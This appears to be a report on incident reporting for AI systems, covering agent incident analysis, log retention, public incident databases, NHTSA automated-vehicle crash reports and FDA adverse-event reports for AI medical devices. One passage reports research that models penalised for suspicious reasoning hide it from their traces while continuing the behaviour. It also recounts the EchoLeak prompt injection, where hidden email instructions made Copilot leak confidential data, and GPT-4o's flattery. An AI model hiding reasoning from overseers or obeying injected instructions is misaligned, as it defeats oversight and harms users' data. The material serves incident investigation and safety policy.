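The final report can establish that the program made an error, that the error delayed the woman's treatment, and that the same error affected other patients. But even the final report cannot establish that she would have lived if a doctor had seen her sooner.

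An authority can be misled if it treats an early guess as a finding. It might order every hospital to check for bias against women while the monitors went on sending empty fields. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that would reduce this risk. Reporters would mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and would describe what the system did separately from what they think caused it. An incident number would link the initial report to later ones, so that any correction to the cause stayed with the original report.

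### Finding the cause when the system is an agent

The triage program makes one calculation for each patient, so an investigator can change one reading and run the program again. An AI agent is harder to investigate because it carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and each step affects the next.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a crew member's mistake back to the conditions at the time, the supervision and the airline's management. The paper divides the possible causes of an incident involving an AI agent into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

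System factors are in place before the task begins. They include the training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes to training had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial.

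Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. A user may give a vague instruction, a tool may fail or give the agent more access than it needs, or a web page may contain false information or hidden commands.

Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handles its inputs. The agent may overlook or misinterpret a relevant input, choose a bad plan, or carry out a good plan badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term only for faults visible in an agent's output or behaviour, and do not assume that agents think like people.

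Each type of cause requires different evidence. An investigator looking for a system factor needs the system prompt, logs from the scaffolding, and the developer's design documents and record of changes. A contextual factor should show up in the user's request, the pages or emails the agent read, and information about each tool: its version, the actions it allowed, its state before and after, and any errors. A cognitive error appears in the agent's actions and in its reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working through a task.

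Reasoning traces can help identify every type of cause, but they are not fully reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a trace does not always match the process that produced the answer. They also cite a finding that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can lead it to omit that reasoning from the trace while continuing the bad behaviour.

The worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Public information was enough to identify a system factor and a contextual factor. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding stopped neither the instructions nor the disclosure. The contextual factor was that Copilot could read an inbox to which an attacker could send email.

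Public information was not enough to identify the cognitive error. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might fix the first problem but do little about the second. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but outsiders would need activity logs, reasoning traces and a record of the changes to judge whether the fix addressed the cause.

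An investigator can test a suspected cause by recreating the incident. This requires the same version of the model and the same settings, including the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a program makes. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to offer secure access to the model, perhaps on their own premises. Their case study relied on public information, so we don't yet know how often complete logs would establish the cause of an agent's failure. They also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to use the logs.

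### The privacy objection to keeping logs

The records that best explain an incident are often the most private. An agent's log may contain a user's emails and bank details, and a triage log describes the health of everyone who came to the emergency department. Removing names does not guarantee privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. If a log records that a 71-year-old woman arrived at a small hospital at 21:40 with nausea, her neighbours could probably identify her.

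Asking for consent works badly in an emergency department, where patients may be too ill to consider the request. Collecting less data protects patients but can remove a reading that an investigator later needs, and nobody would have known in advance that an empty oxygen field mattered.

Ezell and colleagues answer the objection by separating what a company reports from what it keeps. The report would contain the exact version of the system, basic facts about its tools, and logs with the sensitive parts removed. The company would keep the complete logs for a limited period and show them to investigators on request. It would keep them longer after an incident, or if the agent did risky work such as handling money.

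Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored, unless the law required storage. A full investigation may be impossible without these records, so Ezell and colleagues suggest strict limits on who qualifies.

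Keeping logs for thirty days would have been enough to investigate the woman's death, which a doctor questioned after five days. But finding out whether a program makes one group of patients wait eleven minutes longer on average could take a year of records. The triage company could keep each patient's readings and score under a code for a year, while only the hospital held the list linking codes to names. Some risk to privacy would remain, but without any logs the same fault could go on harming patients.

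### What pooled reports can show

Reports taken together can reveal faults that nobody would recognise from a single case. If six hospitals each reported one unexplained low score, an authority might notice that all six had bought the same monitor. But the Commission's form has no field for connected equipment, so the authority would notice only if several people mentioned the monitor in a text box and one official remembered it.

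To count similar incidents, analysts need a taxonomy, or a shared set of categories. Some taxonomies classify incidents by cause and others by harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy records what a system was for, what technology it used and how it failed, and marks each label as known or potential. CSET's taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm. The woman's death could therefore be correctly labeled a data failure in the first taxonomy and a physical injury in the second.

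Sidhu and colleagues do not think the variety of taxonomies is a problem in itself, because a database can use several at once. A bigger problem is that nobody has applied any of them to every case in the AI Incident Database, which hosts several. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* offers another way to sort the database's cases, with ten types of harm and a severity score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

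Categories can also leave out details that matter for prevention. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same automated vehicle, which failed to detect unexpected braking in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other. A taxonomy could record both as collisions that caused injury because road conditions differed from the training data, even though engineers would need to fix different problems. Categories can become obsolete as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

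Pooled cases still help explain how harm comes about. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* used more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms, some intentional, such as misuse, and others unintentional, such as AI failure. The cases are evidence that these mechanisms occur, but they cannot establish how common each one is because of how they reached the database.

### How press coverage distorts the public databases

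The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, with 5,300 attached reports. Members of the public submit cases, mostly from news articles. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor tracks reputable news outlets automatically, and Perset and colleagues planned to let the public submit reports as well. Both collections therefore depend heavily on what journalists hear about and choose to cover.

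Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the database's automated vehicle incidents with the collision reports that companies must send to California's motor vehicle department. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the department received as many as 22 reports in a month.

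The monthly numbers were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199. Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to classify every month by the state of the risk, for example as rare or rapidly expanding. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

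The comparison probably makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database included some cases from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, whereas the department's figures covered autonomous testing in the state. Monthly counts between zero and four also leave little variation to compare. Even so, a regulator with only the database would have missed several major changes in the official figures.

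Press-based counts also lack a denominator, a measure of how much people use a system. Suppose a triage program causes ten known incidents in 100 hospitals one year and 20 in 300 hospitals the next. The count has doubled, but the rate per hospital has fallen by a third. In the California study, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount. More reporting can also raise a count, even if the system is no more dangerous.

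News coverage and databases can also reinforce each other. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A reader who saw both might have taken them for independent evidence.

Despite these faults, the databases can give auditors examples of failures to test for. If a newspaper covered the woman's death, an auditor in another country might read the entry and check how a different triage program handled missing readings. That would happen only if the journalist had found out about the monitor. An article written in the first week would more likely have repeated the company's early suspicion about its training data.

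## Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued Standing General Order 2021-01. The order requires named companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, so regulators do not have to rely on newspapers to learn about them. Few other mandatory reporting systems for AI have run for as long, so there is some evidence of what this one catches and misses.

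### Who must report, and what counts

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in several US cities. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

As of May 2026, the order named 106 manufacturers and operators, according to NHTSA's renewal notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

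A company must report a crash only if the automation was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Without this margin, a car that handed control back to a startled driver two seconds before impact would not count. The crash must also meet one of these thresholds:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the crash involved a strike of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Yes | Yes | 5 days |
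| A vehicle had to be towed away | Yes | No | 5 days |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or hit something | Yes | No | 15th of the next month |

The deadlines start when the company has "notice" of a crash. A news report, a lawsuit or a customer's phone call counts as notice, even if the company has not verified the account. If important details change later, the company must send an update by the 15th of the following month, but it does not have to look for changes.

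The order also avoids the causation problem that makes the EU's trigger hard to apply, because a company must report a crash whether or not the automation caused it. A similar rule for the triage program might require a report on every patient who dies within a day of being ranked. The authority would receive many irrelevant reports, but no company could withhold one by arguing that the patient would have died anyway.

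Companies report the vehicle's make, model and identification number, the road and its surface, what the vehicle was doing before the crash, what it hit, the worst injury alleged and whether police investigated. The form ends with a written narrative. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal information. Companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative (NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*).

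Those three fields contain much of what an outsider would need to understand a crash. Tesla withheld the narratives in reports on its Austin robotaxi service until 2026, when it refiled the reports without the confidentiality claims. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, could then describe all 17 incidents from July 2025 to March 2026, 13 of which had caused only property damage.

### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

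NHTSA has amended the order three times. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, gave companies more time to report and reduced what they must report. Companies now have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. They previously had one day, and had to update the report after ten. Manufacturers of Level 2 systems no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and the $1,000 threshold exempts many minor crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA also shortened the form, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and dropped the monthly report that companies had to file even when they had nothing to report.

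NHTSA had made little use of the one-day deadline, so its loss is less serious than it sounds. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency often did not follow up for several days, while companies had to keep staff available at weekends. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash.

Dropping the towing reports is harder to defend. A car that has to be towed has usually hit something hard, and the agency had no other quick way to learn that a Level 2 system was on. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and the amendment's failure to address companies that underreport crashes.

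The order also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal demands for information. The office last approved it in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026, NHTSA published its plan to renew the approval. It received 14 comments, kept the order unchanged, and in May asked for another three years. The office does not seem to have published a decision by early December. A long gap could matter, because nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

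### What five years of reports contain

NHTSA's analysts counted 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system was on during the 30 seconds before impact. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) breaks down the 1,437 that involved cars and other light vehicles. Of these, 65 happened in the second half of 2021, 148 in 2022, 295 in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025.

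In about 60% of crashes with the system on, the automated vehicle was standing still. Rear-end collisions were the most common type, and in 97% of them another vehicle ran into the automated one. Most of the crashes therefore do not look like failures of the automation, but the software may still be at fault in some, because a car that stops where no human driver would can cause a rear-end collision.

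The agency expects far more reports in future. In its renewal request, it estimated 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. The first figure is about 11 times the number of light-vehicle crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024. The agency at first called the Level 2 figure a high estimate, but by May 2026 the reports were consistent with it.

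### From a report to a recall

NHTSA uses the reports to choose which crashes to look into. It can then inspect vehicles, demand more information, open a defect investigation and press for a recall. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a formal notice and a software update, which may not require taking the car to a garage.

Crash reports helped lead to one Waymo recall. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents in which Waymo cars had hit objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles, or had apparently broken traffic rules. The order required Waymo to report such collisions, and the agency found other incidents in public accounts. Waymo changed its software in late 2024, and in May 2025 it formally recalled the 1,212 cars that had used the old version.

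In autumn 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, after the media covered one such incident in Atlanta. Waymo said it had fully installed corrected software by 17 November 2025, and that December it filed a recall that listed no collisions. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the corrected software was in place (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

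The most recent recalls followed action by a state regulator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Around the same time, one car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the incursions into construction zones an "imminent hazard" and banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and, on 20 November, issued two recalls of its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One dealt with closed lanes, and its remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other dealt with cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

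Neither the closed-lane incidents nor the school bus incidents caused collisions or injuries, so Waymo did not have to report them under the order. The order covers only incidents involving a physical impact. In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to add near misses, but it refused because this would increase the burden on companies. For Waymo, at least, the agency still learned about two serious faults because the cars are conspicuous and other people complained.

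### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left the dragging out of both the report due after one day and the update due after ten. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators and relied on it to show the dragging, which they did not mention aloud. Internet trouble sometimes interrupted the video.

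The omission hid the part of the crash that was most clearly the software's fault. Few drivers could have avoided a person thrown in front of them, but a human driver would probably have got out to look before moving the car. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. The crash and the video led to these actions, whereas the company's written report would have pointed investigators away from the fault.

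California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024. In September, NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million and required it to report more information, including how many miles its cars drove. In November, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the next month.

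The three fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for Cruise, which was spending well over a billion dollars a year. Losing its permits cost the company far more than any of the fines. The order allows much larger fines, up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations, at the rates NHTSA gave for the end of 2024.

Some commenters in 2026 wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. This reply is reasonable for a first report, which is useful mainly because it arrives while the evidence is fresh. The reply is less convincing for the update, and the agency could ask for the video of any crash in which someone went to hospital.

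### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

Cruise knew what had happened and left it out of its report, but a manufacturer of Level 2 systems may not even know that a crash has happened. Customers own the cars, many of which cannot record whether the system was on or send that information to the manufacturer. Unless an owner, lawyer or journalist contacts the company, it has no notice of the crash and therefore no duty to report it.

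Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, its hands-free driving system. Cars using the system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia (Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026)). Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal accident investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed the programme to send crash data.

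The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them. It found that companies differed in how many incidents they reported and how they learned of them, and concluded that NHTSA's data on Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete. It recommended that new cars with Level 2 systems automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash covered by NHTSA's reporting order (NTSB).

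Until that happens, the order can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose one manufacturer's cars have 100 reportable crashes and the company detects 90 of them, while another's have 200 and the company detects only 40. The published data would show 90 crashes for the first company and 40 for the second, although the second company's cars had twice as many crashes. Nobody could calculate from the reports alone that the first company reported 90% of its crashes and the second 20%.

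### Why counts without miles mislead

Operators of driverless fleets usually know about every crash, but the order does not require them to report how far their vehicles drive.

Suppose fleet A reports 60 crashes in a year and drives 30 million miles, while fleet B reports 15 crashes and drives 3 million miles. Fleet A had two crashes per million miles and fleet B had five, so fleet B's crash rate is two and a half times as high. Someone with only the published reports would see that fleet A had four times as many crashes, but not how far each fleet drove, and would choose the wrong fleet to investigate.

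Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which lets researchers calculate a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, used this mileage to study crashes from 2021 to 2024. It first removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads with the automation on. It then estimated that a human driver would normally have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, since many were just scrapes (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

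Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, ranging from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall.

Waymo reports a similar result from its own, more recent data. Over 271 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The company raised the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not measure safety on freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened.

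For most other companies, a crash rate per mile cannot be calculated, or can be calculated only from a mileage figure the company happens to mention. Tesla told investors that its Austin robotaxis had driven about 250,000 miles, and it had reported four crashes over that distance (TechSpot). That is 16 crashes per million miles, but this rate is not comparable with Waymo's 1.3, which leaves out minor crashes. Four crashes are also too few for a reliable rate, and Tesla's cars had a human safety monitor on board.

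NHTSA has declined to collect mileage. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. But the agency needs mileage to decide which fleets to investigate. A company that runs its own driverless taxis already knows its mileage, so reporting it each month would take very little extra work. Mileage would be harder to collect for Level 2 systems, because some manufacturers can't tell how often customers switch them on.

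### What manufacturers and Consumer Reports want changed

In comments on the 2026 renewal, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, opposed keeping the order in its current form. It argued that reporting for Level 2 systems should end because the driver remains in control and NHTSA has other data. About half of new US cars in the 2025 model year offered such a system, and the alliance argued that a reporting duty on that scale should go through the normal rulemaking process. It also asked NHTSA to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in an international regulation on driver assistance.

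The alliance's main complaint was about cost. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, for a total of 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million a year across the industry. The alliance replied that companies must check every crash they hear about to find the few they have to report. Under an older reporting rule, manufacturers sent the agency about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. If checking each one took an hour, at NHTSA's average labour cost of $126 an hour, the annual total would roughly double to $4.7 million. Even a cost several times higher would be modest for an industry that sells about 16 million vehicles a year in the United States.

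Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, filed its comments on the same day and argued for a stricter order. It wanted NHTSA to rarely treat the details of crashes on public roads as confidential. It also wanted any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles to be responsible for finding and reporting their crashes, which would close the gap that the Ford crashes exposed. Under the present definition of notice, a company can reduce its reporting duties by choosing not to collect crash data.

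NHTSA accepted neither side's changes. It said Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and that the 30-second window allows for the handover between car and driver and for drivers' confusion about which is in control. A shorter window would also make new reports harder to compare with old ones. The agency has the better argument on Level 2 reporting, because these systems depend on a driver's attention and NHTSA needs to know about failures like the fatal Ford crashes. Consumer Reports' proposal would do more to make the data complete than any change to the deadlines, though it might lead some manufacturers to remove monitoring equipment unless NHTSA also adopted the NTSB's recommendation.

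### Whether the order has reduced crashes

The alliance also objected that nobody had tried to assess whether the order produces a safety benefit that matches its burden. In its published reply, NHTSA defended its estimate of the burden but cited no study of the benefit, and none seems to exist. The insurance institute and Waymo compared driverless cars with human drivers. Those comparisons don't measure the effect of reporting, since Waymo's cars might have been just as safe if the company had never filed a report.

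Any effect of the order would be hard to isolate because it applied to all the main companies at once, leaving no similar group without it. Earlier data offers little comparison, because before 2021 NHTSA received few timely reports and the older rule did not identify which cars had automation. Software and fleets have also changed constantly since then. A more practical study could record, for every recall of an automated driving system since 2021, whether a crash report, a complaint, a journalist or the company itself first revealed the fault, and how many weeks passed before the repair. The recalls involving gates and chains would count partly in the order's favour, but those involving school buses and closed lanes would not.

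## Adverse-event reports for AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports of medical device failures for far longer than NHTSA has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving. The FDA's reporting system grew up around hardware such as stents and hip implants, but it now also has to capture wrong predictions by AI. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,600 devices that use AI, mostly in radiology (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

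### Who has to report, and what

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives duties to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices.

| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
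| Manufacturer | Event that needs urgent action to protect public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunction, as above | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

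The malfunction rule is broader than Article 73 of the EU AI Act. If the triage program were a medical device on the US market, its manufacturer would have to report the empty-field error even if a nurse had caught it in time. But user facilities have no duty to report malfunctions, so the rule depends on someone at the hospital choosing to tell the manufacturer.

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), along with voluntary reports from patients and health workers. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* warns that a report is not evidence that the device caused the event. Many events go unreported, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from MAUDE because it doesn't record how often devices are used, just as nobody can calculate a crash rate from crash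 reports without mileage.

Companies do not always meet even these duties. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of medical devices in general. The study found that the FDA had let some companies file incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that, as a result, adverse events were undercounted by at least 12,000.

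### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined MAUDE reports on AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. They started with about 950 devices, and their final data covered 823 devices and 943 reports.

Two products account for 63% of the reports. A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319, and a blood glucose meter with a phone app had 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own table does not support the 98% figure, since the four largest product types add up to only 82%. A separate count of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 also found the reports concentrated in a few products, with all 489 reports involving 36 devices.

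A device may have no reports because it is safe, because it is little used, or because nobody has noticed its errors, and it may have many because its manufacturer is conscientious. Babic and colleagues point to a patient-monitoring platform with only two reports, both about emergency alerts that never reached the right people. Many of the 275 reports on the glucose meter, by contrast, described user mistakes, such as testing with an expired strip.

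The reports are also incomplete. None of the 943 included the location of the event, which matters more for AI devices than for most others because an AI device's accuracy can depend on the local patients and equipment. The date was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for medical devices overall, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13% overall.

Some of the labels are also wrong. MAUDE classifies events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths, and 91% of the AI reports were malfunctions. Two were deaths, both of glucose-meter users, and both reports indicated that the meter did not contribute to the death. In another case, a program for assessing blood flow to the heart gave a false negative for a hospital patient. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

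Adverse-event reports often don't make clear whether the AI was involved. Reviewers of 429 reports on AI devices judged 108 potentially related to the AI and found that another 148 had too little information to tell. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the FDA's AI list. Only 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

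Researchers classified 266 adverse-event reports for AI medical devices from 2015 to October 2021. In 82% of them, the device had trouble acquiring data, usually because a mechanical or electrical fault stopped it from working. Only 25 reports described errors in the algorithm. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

Two-thirds of those 266 reports described hazards that had not yet hurt anyone, which is some evidence that requiring reports of malfunctions produces warnings that would be missed if only harm had to be reported. Problems with how people used the devices made up only 7% of the reports, but 10 of those 18 involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. For instance, five people had heart attacks while a home heart monitor indicated a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and at least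 one of the five delayed seeking help because of the normal reading. The true difference in harm rates is probably smaller, since few people would report their own harmless mistakes.

### Recalls that no report preceded

Under US law, a recall is the removal or correction of a product that breaks FDA rules, so a software update can count as one. Manufacturers normally start recalls themselves. If adverse-event reports worked well as a warning system, most recalled devices should have some.

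*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Only 14 of the 43 had any report in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse-event database, and 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. The study matched records by device and manufacturer name, so it may have missed a few.

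Reports are still somewhat informative, because devices that have them are recalled more often. In the same data, manufacturers had recalled 27% of the devices with a MAUDE report and 3% of those without one. In the count of 691 devices, the figures were 39% and 4%. Neither comparison shows that the reports led to the recalls, because some reports may have been filed after a recall drew attention to the device.

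Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

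Chen, Teng and colleagues found in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that manufacturers attributed half of AI device recalls to the design of the device or its software. Many of those faults were presumably present before the first sale, when better testing could have found them. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. This difference fits that explanation, although the two groups had only 30 recalls in total.

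### Why single reports miss statistical failure

*21 C.F.R. Subpart A* defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim on the label. This definition works for a pump that stops or a probe that cracks, because anyone who looks at the device can see that it has failed.

Reporting adverse events individually works badly for devices that estimate probabilities. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is not necessarily a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device estimates an 80% chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are clearly wrong, because about 80 should have been ill. But a report on any one of those patients would not reveal the problem.

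A drop in accuracy is just as hard to see from inside one hospital. Suppose a program that checks brain scans for bleeding is labeled as finding 90% of bleeds, but it finds only 80% after the hospitals using it change their scanner settings.

| | One hospital, one month | 20 hospitals, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bleed | 10 | 200 |
| Expected misses at 90% | 1 | 20 |
| Expected misses at 80% | 2 | 40 |
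| Chance of at least that many misses (2 or 40) if the program still finds 90% | 26% | Less than 0.01% |

A hospital that sees two missed bleeds in a month has no reason to be alarmed, because that would happen in about one month in four even if the program performed exactly as labeled. But 40 misses in a month across 20 hospitals would be almost impossible to explain by bad luck. To see this, someone has to add up the hospitals' cases and know which patients really had a bleed.

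The FDA might still learn of some of the misses, because the harm rule applies whether or not the device malfunctioned. If a patient dies and the missed bleed may have contributed, the hospital and the manufacturer must both report it. But if one miss in ten led to a report, the agency would receive four reports a month instead of two, among the two million it gets each year. Without the number of scans, it could not rule out that the increase came from more hospitals buying the program.

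A fall from 90% to 80% arguably meets the legal definition of a malfunction, because the program no longer performs as labeled. But the manufacturer has to report the malfunction only after becoming aware of it, and no individual complaint would reveal it.

Even if the program finds the promised 90% of bleeds overall, it can miss a much larger share in one group of patients. If it finds the bleed in 92% of 1,800 patients and in 72% of another 200, it has found 1,800 of 2,000 bleeds, or exactly 90%. The smaller group could be older patients, or everyone scanned on one make of machine.

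Babic and colleagues describe two ways a working program can go wrong after sale. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for example when a device trained on obese younger men starts to assess older men of normal weight. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease changes. A third problem is instability, in which two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get very different results. MAUDE has no category for any of these, because none is an event that happens to one patient.

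A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored 0.63 in real hospitals on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Its manufacturer had claimed up to 0.83. In 2020 the program's alerts more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients arrived, partly because it could not reliably distinguish the virus from bacterial sepsis. Researchers discovered both problems by analysing data from large numbers of patients.

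The triage program's empty-field error, by contrast, is a fault in how the program handles one input, and a single well-documented case is enough to expose it. Individual reports remain a good way to find such faults.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine-learning software that identifies parts of the anatomy and plots the shortest valid path between two points.

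In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found in 2026 that the FDA had received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events between the change and late 2025. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured, mostly when the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. One of them claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

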